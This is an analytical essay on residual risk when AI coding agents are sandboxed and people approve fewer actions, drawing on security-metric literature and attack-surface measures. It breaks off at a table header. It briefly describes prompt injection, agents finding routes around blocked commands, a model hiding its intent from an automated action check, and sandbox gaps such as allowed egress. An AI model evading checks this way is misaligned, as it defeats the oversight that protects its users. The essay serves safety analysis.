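# Measuring the risk that remains when AI agents are sandboxed and people review them less

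## Sandboxes, human review and the meaning of residual risk

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, calling web services and sending messages, whereas a chatbot returns text. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a developer's machine. The two most important safeguards for these products are human review and sandboxes. In human review, a person checks the agent's work, for instance by approving each command before it runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and processes the agent can access, whatever the agent tries to do.

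Since late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have relied more on sandboxes and less on human review, so agents work in a restricted environment and people approve fewer of their actions. The companies say this improves safety as well as speed. Whether it improves safety depends on how much risk remains after the change, and knowing that the sandbox works is not enough to determine that.

### What an agent does and what a sandbox restricts

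Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the source files, changes some of them, downloads a software package, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Each step is an ordinary computer operation that runs with the user's permissions, so unless something limits the agent, it can access whatever the user can, including other projects, saved passwords and company servers.

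Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three sources of risk. A user may ask for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Or an outsider may attack the agent, often by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from what its user wants. A sandbox is attractive because it works the same way against all three. For example, nobody can steal a password from a sandbox that never contained it.

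Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing* describes the default limits of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is a typical case. Commands can read most of the computer but can write only inside the current project folder. Network requests go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows traffic only to approved domains. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. The file and network restrictions depend on each other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the private keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to gain network access.

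Sandboxes differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and network connections. An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the user's machine while the kernel blocks certain operations, and it starts almost instantly. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

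*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents, puts containers and operating-system sandboxes in one class because both share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to break through the layer that separates the machine from the host. Some products fall between the two. gVisor, for example, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. Virtualization provides stronger isolation than containers, but a survey of coding agents, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), calls it "not a panacea".

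Anthropic uses all three designs. Its chat product runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic says it chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers often cannot judge whether a command is dangerous, while programmers usually can.

A sandbox may contain only part of an agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's file-editing tools or the add-on programs that connect it to other services. Anthropic's documentation says that this sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. A container or virtual machine, by contrast, can hold the entire agent. *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox.

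### Four forms of human review

The most familiar form of review is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve a single action before taking it. When Claude Code launched, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. This is the only form of review in which a person decides on individual actions before they take effect.

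A person can also review the agent's plan and accept or correct it before work begins. This takes far less attention, but the agent may depart from the plan as it works. Some of the developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) instead added a human check partway through longer tasks, so that the user could steer the agent before it strayed too far.

With interruption, the agent proceeds unless someone stops it, so someone must be watching and recognise trouble in time. Experienced Claude Code users tend to work this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that they both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do.

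Finally, people can read logs after the run. When OpenAI (2026) runs Codex internally, it records user requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. If a security alert comes in, an AI system sorts through these records and the company's security team reviews its analysis. Log review can uncover a problem and limit its spread, but it comes too late to prevent the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, similarly argues that when an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible step, the person is notified but has no control.

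Of these four, a sandbox usually replaces the permission prompt, although it is a setting that comes with the sandbox that removes the prompt. Claude Code has one mode in which sandboxed commands run without approval and another in which every command still goes through the normal permission process. Both modes have the same file and network limits, so a company could use the sandbox and keep the prompts, though few would want to because they would lose most of the convenience. The benefit of the sandbox and the risk added by dropping review are therefore separate quantities.

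Figures from OpenAI show how far sandboxing and automated checks can displace human review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot, which they call illustrative, of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 crossed the sandbox boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted the user. OpenAI instead sent them to an automated action check, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. It approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so a person ruled on 3 of the 10,000 actions.

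Isolation can also hinder log review. Security teams at companies assessing Claude Cowork found that the monitoring software on their computers could not record activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Residual risk and its parts

Residual risk is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", according to the plainest of three definitions in the *residual risk* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. The international standard ISO Guide 73, reproduced in BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, defines it as risk remaining after "risk treatment" and notes that it can include unidentified risk. This note matters a good deal for agents, because a list of known weaknesses and their fixes leaves out whatever nobody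 has thought of yet.

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into two components: how likely a failure is, and how much damage one could do. It calls the theoretical maximum of the damage the blast radius. In the company's account, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius grows as agents gain capabilities and access. For a single action, two components are enough. For a company that runs agents all day, a third quantity matters as much, namely exposure, or how much the agents do. Over any period, then:

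expected damage = number of actions × chance of failure per action × average damage per failure

The table uses invented numbers to show why exposure cannot be left out. In the first row, a team approves its agents' actions by hand. In the second, it has added a sandbox and dropped most approval prompts. Each action is half as likely to end in a failure, but the agents take five times as many actions because they rarely have to wait for approval. In the third, the sandbox also keeps them away from the most valuable data.

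| Invented case | Actions per month | Chance of failure per action | Average damage per failure | Expected damage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, no sandbox | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Sandbox, few prompts | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Sandbox, few prompts, less within reach | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

Between the first two rows, the expected damage per action falls from 50 cents to 25, but the team's agents take five times as many actions, so the monthly total rises two and a half times. The team may be content with that because it gets five times the work, but it cannot say that its total risk went down. The total falls only if the expected damage per action, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, shrinks by more than a factor of five, as it does in the third row.

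Exposure has been growing, at least at the extreme. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. These figures do not isolate the effect of sandboxing, and a longer run does not necessarily contain more dangerous actions. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that exposure stays the same when interruptions are removed.

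The chance of failure per action has parts of its own. The agent must attempt something harmful, the reviewer must let it through, and the sandbox must fail to stop it. How much a team loses by dropping review therefore depends on the reviewer's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through. If reviewers miss nine dangerous actions in ten, removing them raises the chance of failure by only about a ninth. If they miss one in ten, removing them raises it tenfold, and the sandbox has to make up the whole difference. (These numbers are invented too.)

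Researchers have started to build formal models of residual risk. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes the residual risk of one action using four factors, which are the likelihood of each kind of threat, its impact, the active controls, and how open the action remains to the threat after those controls. It warns that people often conflate the four. Putting real values into such a model is harder. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) simulated 5,000 trajectories over uncertain parameter values, but still cautions that its scores are useful for comparison and are not estimates of absolute loss.

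### The trade as developers state it

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, which is the figure people quote most often. The case for the change rested on approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the figure and wrote, "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." Its example was a ready-made container it publishes for running Claude Code unattended, with no approval of individual actions.

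Other companies make a similar offer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation says that users are no longer trusting only the agent's intentions, because the agent works within enforced limits. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said in February 2026 that it had built its sandbox to reduce interruptions while improving security. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) presents the dilemma more evenly, saying that human review improves safety but limits autonomy, while standing credentials (permanent access rights) preserve autonomy but increase risk. Microsoft responded by moving control from the model to the software around it.

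*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a different reason for relaxing review. It would loosen approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The developers' argument relies on the strength of the sandbox rather than the agent's record, so it would apply even to a newly deployed agent.

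The reduction of about 84% in the prompts users saw means that they were interrupted far less. It does not measure how many of the removed prompts concerned a dangerous action, how many of those actions a person would have refused, or whether the sandbox stopped them instead. Anthropic's 2026 account gives no count of harmful actions before and after the change. A user could cut prompts by close to 100% by switching them off and installing no sandbox, with no other safeguard in their place.

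The number of prompts still matters for safety. Trębacz and colleagues list what frustrated users do when an agent asks too often: they switch to a mode with no restrictions, approve commands they do not understand, or write sweeping exceptions. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". If users would otherwise do these things, a sandbox with few prompts may well be safer, but that claim needs evidence about how users behave. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene and what recovery follows, since the mere presence of an approval button proves little, and the same reasoning applies to its absence.

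### Three different containment claims

The developers' case runs together three statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that **the agent cannot get out**. This depends on whether the boundary, such as a kernel or virtual machine, holds and whether the software around it has flaws. Engineers can inspect the design and attackers can test it. The settings matter as much as the design. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, and an administrator has to change a setting to make it refuse. A claim about the sandbox's design may therefore not hold on a particular laptop.

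A separate claim is that **the damage inside is bounded**. The evidence for it is an inventory of everything the agent can read, change or contact while it stays within the rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, any setup that permits egress, meaning network traffic out of the sandbox, can leak data the agent can read, and any setup with a writable project folder lets the agent alter the code in it. The altered code then leaves the sandbox, because the developer's purpose is to ship it. The claim of bounded damage can fail even when the boundary holds, as when files left Claude Cowork through a destination that its rules allowed.

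The most important claim in trading human review for sandboxing is that people can safely review less. Inspecting the sandbox cannot establish this, because the claim compares risk with more and less review. Testing it requires knowing what reviewers would have caught, how much more the agents do without them, and what happens among the actions that nobody now sees. On the last point, Trębacz and colleagues state that a model hiding its intent may act within the sandbox in ways their automated check does not detect.

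This claim does not follow from the other two either. An agent that never escapes its sandbox and can damage only one project folder may still ruin that folder more often once nobody is checking. A sandbox with known gaps could still leave a team better off if its reviewers were approving nearly everything anyway. The answer also depends on what the team did before. Dropping the prompts may add risk if a careful reviewer used to read each command, but the same sandbox almost certainly removes some risk if the user had already given the agent full access.

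## Why security is hard to measure

A number for a sandbox's strength would help show whether it makes up for lost human review. Other fields have such numbers. *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics* (Bellovin, 2006) gives the example of a timber-framed wall, which earns a one-hour fire rating with one combination of studs and insulation and a two-hour rating with a thicker one. Bellovin reluctantly concluded that software has no equivalent and cannot have one without a major change in technology.

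How much this matters depends on the claim. Calling a sandbox secure is an absolute claim, while calling it safer than the arrangement it replaced is a comparative one. A claim can also be limited to a stated attacker, as when testers report that a particular team failed to breach a sandbox in a week. Developers who offer a sandbox in place of human review need to make a comparative claim, but critics of security metrics have mostly attacked absolute ones.

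### Brittle software and weak layers

Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, starts from two axioms: all software has bugs, and anything that can go wrong will. Security software therefore has bugs too, and some of them will affect security. Even a carefully audited program may contain an unsuspected hole that an attacker can exploit very quickly, and there is no measure of how much effort a clever enemy needs to find it. Bellovin calls software brittle because "one bug can shatter it" all at once, whereas a fire has to burn its way through a wall.

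Bellovin argues that stacking several defences, the usual remedy, increases strength at best in proportion to the number of layers, because a broken layer does nothing to slow the attack on the next one. If each layer takes an attacker two days to break (an invented figure), a third layer adds two more days, whereas defenders would like each layer to multiply the difficulty. Layers can also interfere with each other, and engineers have no science of how to combine them. An attacker can even buy a copy of the system and practise at home.

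All of this applies to coding agents, whose sandboxes anyone can install and study. Their safeguards can also interfere with each other. For example, users who get too many approval prompts may switch to a mode with no restrictions.

The argument assumes an opponent who searches for the weak point, such as an outside attacker or a malicious user. Ordinary mistakes involve no such search, so the failure rates of independent layers multiply. If a sandbox blocks nine in ten careless deletions and a reviewer independently catches half of the rest, only one in twenty gets through. An agent that looks for a way around a blocked command falls between these cases, and the more capable and persistent it is, the better Bellovin's description fits it.

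### Formulas that nobody has checked

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed a significant part of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. It classified the work by what researchers tried to quantify, what they assumed and how they validated the result, and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers lacked the data from systems in real use that they needed to test the methods and compare them with each other. They had also taken many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they hold for security.

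New evidence could answer Verendel's objection, unlike Bellovin's. Verendel calls quantified security a weak hypothesis because it lacks support, and does not claim that anyone has disproved it. Little support has appeared since. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, wrote that the problem "stubbornly remains open". Longueira-Romero, Iglesias and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?*, collected 531 metrics and kept 169 that might suit embedded systems, the small computers inside cars and other machines. They cite earlier reviewers who found that hardly any security indicator had solid theory or evidence behind it.

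*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argued that Verendel's paper set too high a standard with its central hypothesis, that quantitative information can correctly represent security. Nobody could defend the same claim about health, the post argued, yet many aspects of health can be usefully measured, and a measure can be useful without being correct.

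This point is fair but limited. Doctors rely on blood pressure because long studies have linked it to strokes and heart disease, and Verendel found no comparable studies for most security measures. The formal models of agent risk described earlier also lack such studies.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made a more general argument, based on logic, that would apply even to well-built software. No observation can show that a system is secure, because security is a claim about the future, and a system with no known flaw may have one that nobody has found yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password was secure, since it may just not have been compromised yet.

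We can define a system as secure if nothing bad will ever happen to it. A person might then make two claims about a safeguard X.

- X is sufficient: every system that has X is secure. A counterexample is a system that has X and suffers a breach. People can observe breaches, so they can refute this claim.
- X is necessary: every secure system has X. A counterexample is a system that lacks X and is secure. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute this claim.

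Applied to the two safeguards in the trade, this gives four claims:

| Claim | What would refute it | Could anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is sufficient | One harmful outcome despite the sandbox | Yes |
| Human review is sufficient | One harmful outcome despite review | Yes |
| The sandbox is necessary | An agent with no sandbox that will never do harm | No |
| Human review is necessary | An agent with no review that will never do harm | No |

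Experience can therefore disprove only one side of the argument over human review. An incident tomorrow could show that a developer was wrong to say the sandbox is enough, but even years in which unreviewed agents do no harm cannot show that a critic was wrong to say a person must approve every command. The critic may still be right.

After a breach, the developer can repair the flaw and claim that the new version of the sandbox is sufficient. The old breach does not refute this new claim. Herley describes the same habit among designers who work from a list of security goals, and who lengthen the list when an attacker does something it did not cover. The claim "the sandbox is sufficient" can therefore be tested only as far as the sandbox, including its settings, is specified.

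Herley mainly worries that safeguards pile up. A new attack, real or imagined, can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one that people believe is necessary. His example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 random passwords of moderate strength would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. Using separate passwords is sufficient to protect each account from a breach elsewhere, but treating this as necessary for every account requires people to memorise more than they can.

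Permission prompts can have the same problem. Herley thinks wasted effort matters most when a safeguard repeatedly uses resources, especially people's attention, as every prompt does. People also can't rank these safeguards by importance if the only justification for them is an untestable claim. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice matters most for ordinary users.

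Security is hard to measure even with mathematical proof, because a proof must assume what an attacker can and cannot do. An attacker who does something the proof assumed was impossible exposes the error. But if the proof assumes attackers have a power they lack, nothing ever exposes the mistake, and the defender keeps defending against that power. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) observes that attackers keep finding flaws in systems despite provable security.

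Herley's argument applies only to claims about an open-ended future. The claim "no agent in this setup will leak a password this year" has a deadline, so an observer can check it when the year ends. An estimate of residual risk, such as expected damage per month, can be checked in the same way. In practice, checking may be difficult because the harm may be so rare that a year of observation reveals none, and because people may not recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Herley has to assume that they do, whereas Pendleton and colleagues allow for defenders who are wrong about the state of their own system, for instance because they missed a break-in.

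### Measuring the attacker's effort

Long before these critiques, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed a way to put numbers on security in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Several of them worked on reliability, where engineers state the probability that a machine will run for a given time without failing. Security had only rankings such as the Orange Book, a US government scheme that graded systems by their safeguards and how their makers developed them. A higher grade did not guarantee that a system would resist attack better in use.

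Time is a poor scale for security, because a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues proposed to replace it with the attacker's effort, a broad measure that takes in money, hours, skill and experience, including practice on another copy of the system. Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. The security of the system is then a function,

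R(e) = P(E > e),

which is the probability that the system withstands an amount of effort e. In the simplest case each further unit of effort has the same small chance of success, whatever happened before, and R(e) = exp(−λe), where 1/λ is the average effort per breach. If that average were ten hours (an invented figure), the system would withstand five hours of attack with a probability of 61%, ten hours with 37% and twenty hours with 14%.

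This measure leaves out how much effort attackers will spend, which depends on who they are and what they hope to gain. A company needs both quantities to estimate its chance of a breach this year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately kept them separate because resistance to a given effort is closer to being a property of the system.

They doubted that the simplest case, in which an attacker's chance of success per hour stays constant, was realistic. Attackers tend to try their best ideas first, which should lower the chance over time, but they also learn from failure, which should raise it. Nobody knew whether the two effects might cancel out. They also questioned the simple formula's assumption that a hundred attackers who spend an hour each are equivalent to one who spends a hundred hours. The most awkward problem was that attackers sometimes have to invent an attack nobody has thought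 of, so even in principle there may be no complete list of attacks from which to calculate a probability. They advised researchers to begin with systems of modest security, where breaches happen often enough to count, and to have "tame" attackers try to breach them.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden took this up in a pilot with members of Littlewood's group, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). *On the modelling of preventive security* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) describes a later experiment in which undergraduates attacked a network of personal computers connected to a server and continuously reported what they were doing. For *Security intrusion process* (1997), students attacked a distributed system, one spread over several connected computers, while the researchers recorded their activity.

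The main result came from *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997). Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that an attack has a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase, and that attackers succeed mostly in the standard phase. The breaches in that phase were statistically equivalent, and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, as in the simplest case above. They concluded that traditional reliability engineering methods could apply to security after all.

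The student experiments are evidence that people can measure effort to breach, but the conditions were favourable: the attackers were undergraduates, and the exponential pattern covers only the standard phase. A well-made sandbox should already withstand standard attacks, so its owner has more reason to worry about the innovative phase. Jonsson and Olovsson expected success in that phase to be rare, but an innovative attacker is looking for Bellovin's unsuspected hole. Nine years later Bellovin still saw no metric for the effort that a clever enemy needs, which is consistent with the student results.

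AI agents add a further difficulty because measurements of effort in human hours do not carry over to them. An hour of a student's work has a fairly stable meaning, but an agent can make many attempts in parallel with little effort. A sandbox that would take a person months to escape might therefore be easy for an agent.

### Comparing two configurations

People who defend security metrics usually make modest claims for them. Pendleton and colleagues say they are useful in practice for comparing two systems, or one system in two periods. Longueira-Romero and colleagues want metrics that can compare versions of a device and evaluations over time. They also report that Savola consulted 141 security experts in 21 countries and drew up 19 criteria for a good metric. He concluded that no metric could meet all of them, so none can measure security as a whole.

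Bellovin's critique applies much less to comparisons where one setup is at least as good as the other in every respect. If two sandboxes are identical except that only the first contains a password, the second is safer for the password, however hard either is to break. Measures of attack surface, which count the points where an attacker could get in or data could get out, rely partly on this kind of reasoning. It doesn't work when each setup is better in some respect. A team that adds a sandbox and drops human review gains one protection and loses another, so it has to know how much each reduces risk.

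Herley's critique also applies to comparisons between people who use a safeguard and people who don't, although a clear difference can still settle whether the safeguard helps. If users clearly fare better, the claim that it helps is established, and if they fare worse, the reverse is true. But if there is no visible difference, a supporter has three good excuses for the result.

A backup safeguard may be valuable and still show no effect, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may also ignore a weakness while they have an easier route to the same target, so fixing it may show no effect either. And the harm may be too rare to measure. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, a meaningful comparison would probably need millions of users over several years. But if someone can always use one of these reasons to explain why a safeguard shows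 no effect, nothing can refute their claim that it works. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference, and to give up the claim if it makes none.

A developer who claims that people can safely review less is hoping to find that less review makes no difference. If a company drops its approval prompts and has three quiet months, its sandbox may be excellent. Or its agents may have tried nothing harmful in that time, in which case nobody has learned whether the prompts were needed. An uneventful record therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard was useless, and the same uncertainty lets people keep defending safeguards that are.

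Herley's remedy would require both sides to say what evidence would prove them wrong. Supporters of review would have to say when it should help, such as when an agent attempts a harmful action that the sandbox permits. Their claim would fail if outcomes in those cases were the same with and without a reviewer. Developers would have to say how much worse outcomes could get before they gave up their own claim, and whether they were counting harm per action or per month.

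Even a sound comparison may not show how many times safer one system is than another. In slides from a NIST workshop on software vulnerabilities, the speaker argued that in most cases it is "nonsense" to call one program five times as vulnerable as another, because vulnerability is a quality and has no unit. Counting known vulnerabilities does not solve this problem. The speaker thought the real difficulty was prediction, because people want to know how a program will fare and conditions make that hard to predict. A company can report that it had half as many incidents this year as last, but saying that its agents are now twice as safe is a forecast, which needs an argument that next year will resemble this one.

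Rankings can mislead as well. A list of the most dangerous types of software error, published in 2019, multiplied a score for how common each type was by a score for how severe it was, which appeared to give the two equal weight. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) applied this formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from that year. The top twenty types were exactly the twenty most common, and they included only one of the ten most severe. A few types were far more common than the others, while severity varied much less, so frequency almost entirely determined the ranking. A combined score for agents could go wrong in the same way if thousands of trivial blocked actions outweighed a single serious one.

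### Claims limited to a stated attacker

A fire rating is possible because the test specifies the fire. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a figure for a system's security to specify the threat, just as a reliability figure, strictly speaking, applies only to a given environment.

Security can already be measured in a few areas. Pendleton and colleagues count password strength among the better understood measures. Testers run a given cracking program against a password and count the guesses it needs. The count changes with the program, so a defender who does not know which attacker to expect may have to try several. Researchers have also had great success in measuring the strength of the basic components of cryptography, but they are far less able to measure the security of whole systems.

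A claim of this kind survives Herley's critique if it is specific enough to be refuted. A breach within forty hours would refute the claim that "this sandbox will withstand this team for forty hours." But if the claim is that the sandbox will withstand anyone short of a sufficiently motivated attacker, someone defending the claim can say after any breach that the attacker was sufficiently motivated. Herley also warns that someone who defines a secure password as one that withstands many guesses can prove that longer passwords are more secure without showing whether their owners suffer fewer thefts.

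Verendel's and Bellovin's objections apply to what people infer from such a test. If a team attacks a sandbox for forty hours and fails, the result is solid only for that team and that version of the sandbox. To conclude that real attackers will fail too, someone has to show that sandboxes that withstand more attacks in tests are breached less often in use, and Verendel could not find that validation. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the success rate from a run of failed attacks, but the limit holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a single new bug can make the next attack different.

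With AI agents, the attacker in the threat model may be the agent itself, and developers replace their models every few months. A more capable model in an unchanged sandbox is a new attacker, so test results from the old model do not cover it.

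## Measuring the attack surface of a sandbox

A sandbox's attack surface consists of the requests an agent can make to the operating system, the files it can open and the network destinations it can contact. These stay the same when a company installs a more capable model, and engineers can count them without knowing who will attack, how skilled the attacker will be or which flaws the software contains. But the count doesn't give a probability of failure, and for agents it can easily leave out the openings that matter most.

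### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

The idea of an attack surface comes from Microsoft, where a security group had just audited Windows Server 2003. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003), written by a member of that group, advised people to install only the product features they need, so that less code is open to future attack. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) turned this advice into a measurement.

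Howard and colleagues wanted to know how a software company could tell whether a new release was more secure than the last one. Companies usually counted known bugs or published security warnings. A count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones and gives the same weight to bugs that are easy to exploit and bugs that are hard to exploit. A count of published warnings doesn't account for a machine's settings, which can determine whether a flaw is open to attack. The researchers proposed counting opportunities for attack instead, meaning the features of a system that attackers are most likely to use.

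They sorted these features along three dimensions. The first is the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or can use to gain that control. The second is the channels, such as network connections and shared files, and the rules for communicating over them. The third is access rights, since a folder that everyone can change gives an attacker more opportunities than one that only its owner can change.

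For Windows, Howard and colleagues listed 20 types of opportunity for attack and gave each a weight. An open network socket, where a program listens for connections, added 1.0. An installed service added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights, so a service with both properties added 2.1. By this measure, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 had a much smaller attack surface than earlier versions. Switching on the web server raised the total only slightly on Windows Server 2003 but dramatically on Windows NT 4.0. They thought these differences fitted anecdotal evidence about how secure the versions were.

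Both the weights and the list of types were matters of judgement. Howard had started with 17 types. Pincus and Wing added three more after noticing that he had left out scripting engines, the programs that run code embedded in web pages and documents. Until then, scripting engines had added nothing to any version's total. Anyone measuring an agent's sandbox faces the same problem, because an opening left off the list counts as zero.

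Howard and colleagues claimed only that one system was more secure than another along the chosen dimensions, provided both faced the same threats. They saw this limited claim as an advantage because security analysts are more willing to rank threats than to assign them absolute numbers, and because a relative measure doesn't require estimating the probability of an attack.

### Damage, effort and three totals

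Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced the list of Windows features with a general rule. A resource belongs to the attack surface if an attacker can use it to send data into the system or to get data out. There are three types of resource:

- Methods are the pieces of program code that receive or send data.
- Channels are the connections that an attacker can use, such as network sockets.
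- Data items are stored objects, such as files, through which data can pass indirectly. An attacker might write a file that the system reads later.

In an agent's sandbox, the methods would include the code that handles the agent's requests to the operating system. The channels would include its connection to the network proxy, and the data items would include the project folder.

Some resources are more useful to an attacker than others, so Manadhata and Wing divide each resource's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to access it. They estimate damage potential from the privileges a method runs with, the protocol a channel uses or the type of a data item. They estimate effort by scoring the access rights an attacker would need, whereas Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure the hours of work.

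Suppose a method that runs with full administrator rights has a damage potential of 10 (the values here are invented). If anyone on the internet can call it, the effort is 1, and the method adds 10/1 = 10 to the total. If only a logged-in administrator can call it, the effort is 10, and the method adds 10/10 = 1.

The attack surface is then a set of three totals,

⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) ⟩,

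where d is damage potential, e is effort, and the sums run over the methods m, the channels c and the data items i.

The researchers tried this on two FTP servers, programs that transfer files over a network. They searched each program's source code for methods that read or write outside data, and watched the program run to find its channels and data items.

| FTP server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
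|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

ProFTPD's total for methods is about 20% smaller than Wu-FTPD's, while Wu-FTPD's total for data items is about 7% smaller than ProFTPD's. The researchers did not add the totals together. They suggested choosing ProFTPD if the main worry is intruders gaining administrator rights, and Wu-FTPD if it is the safety of files. Results for two mail servers were also mixed. Courier had the smaller total for channels, and Cyrus had the smaller totals for methods and data items.

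The metric has a limited mathematical justification. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, a summary of work by Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, reports that against the same attacker, a larger surface leads to more potential attacks. If system A has everything that system B has plus one more method, every potential attack on B also works against A, and the extra method makes at least one more possible. But the proof requires everything else about the two systems to be equal, and it counts any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system as a potential attack, even if the sequence is harmless.

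The totals also don't reflect how likely each resource is to have an exploitable flaw. The calculation could multiply each ratio by that probability, but nobody can predict software flaws well enough to estimate it. The researchers therefore set it to 1, assuming that every resource has a flaw. This is cautious and keeps the total independent of which flaws anyone has found so far, but it means nobody can calculate a probability of harm from the total.

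They give an example in which the totals mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores 1,000, while a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999 scores 999. The second system is intuitively less secure despite its lower score. The researchers say they compare only similar systems, where they don't expect such extremes. With agents, such extremes are easy to produce, since an administrator can remove hundreds of minor features from a sandbox and then connect it to the company's payment system.

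Checks on the method have mostly examined its components. In a survey, a majority of 20 experienced Linux administrators agreed with the three types of resource and with the ratio. An analysis of 110 Microsoft security bulletins found that the measures of privilege, access rights and so on were related to the severity of flaws as expected. As of 2007, however, the researchers had not compared any system's totals with the attacks it suffered in use. Verendel found that most measures of security lacked this kind of validation.

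### Five sandbox products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that can run AI-generated code, each installed with default settings on the same type of server. Each product relies on an engine, the software that isolates the code. Three engines run virtual machines, gVisor supplies a substitute kernel, and daytona's engine runs ordinary containers.

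Their threat model covers an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure the operator trusts. It excludes attacks between customers who share a service, attacks that infer secrets from processor behaviour, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. They did not carry out any break-ins, so the results describe conditions that could help or hinder an attacker.

The study uses six measures. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested from inside each sandbox how many of 14 kernel features linked to earlier attacks they could reach, and ran 28 checks for leaked details of the host machine. They examined which extra Linux protections an operator could add. They used public records to collect the flaws published for each engine over two years and to check how promptly each product adopts new versions of its engine. They also looked for public fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge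 numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs.

| Product | Type of engine | Kernel features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Protections the operator cannot add (of 6 tested) | Published engine flaws (escape-type) | Engine version installed | Public fuzzing |
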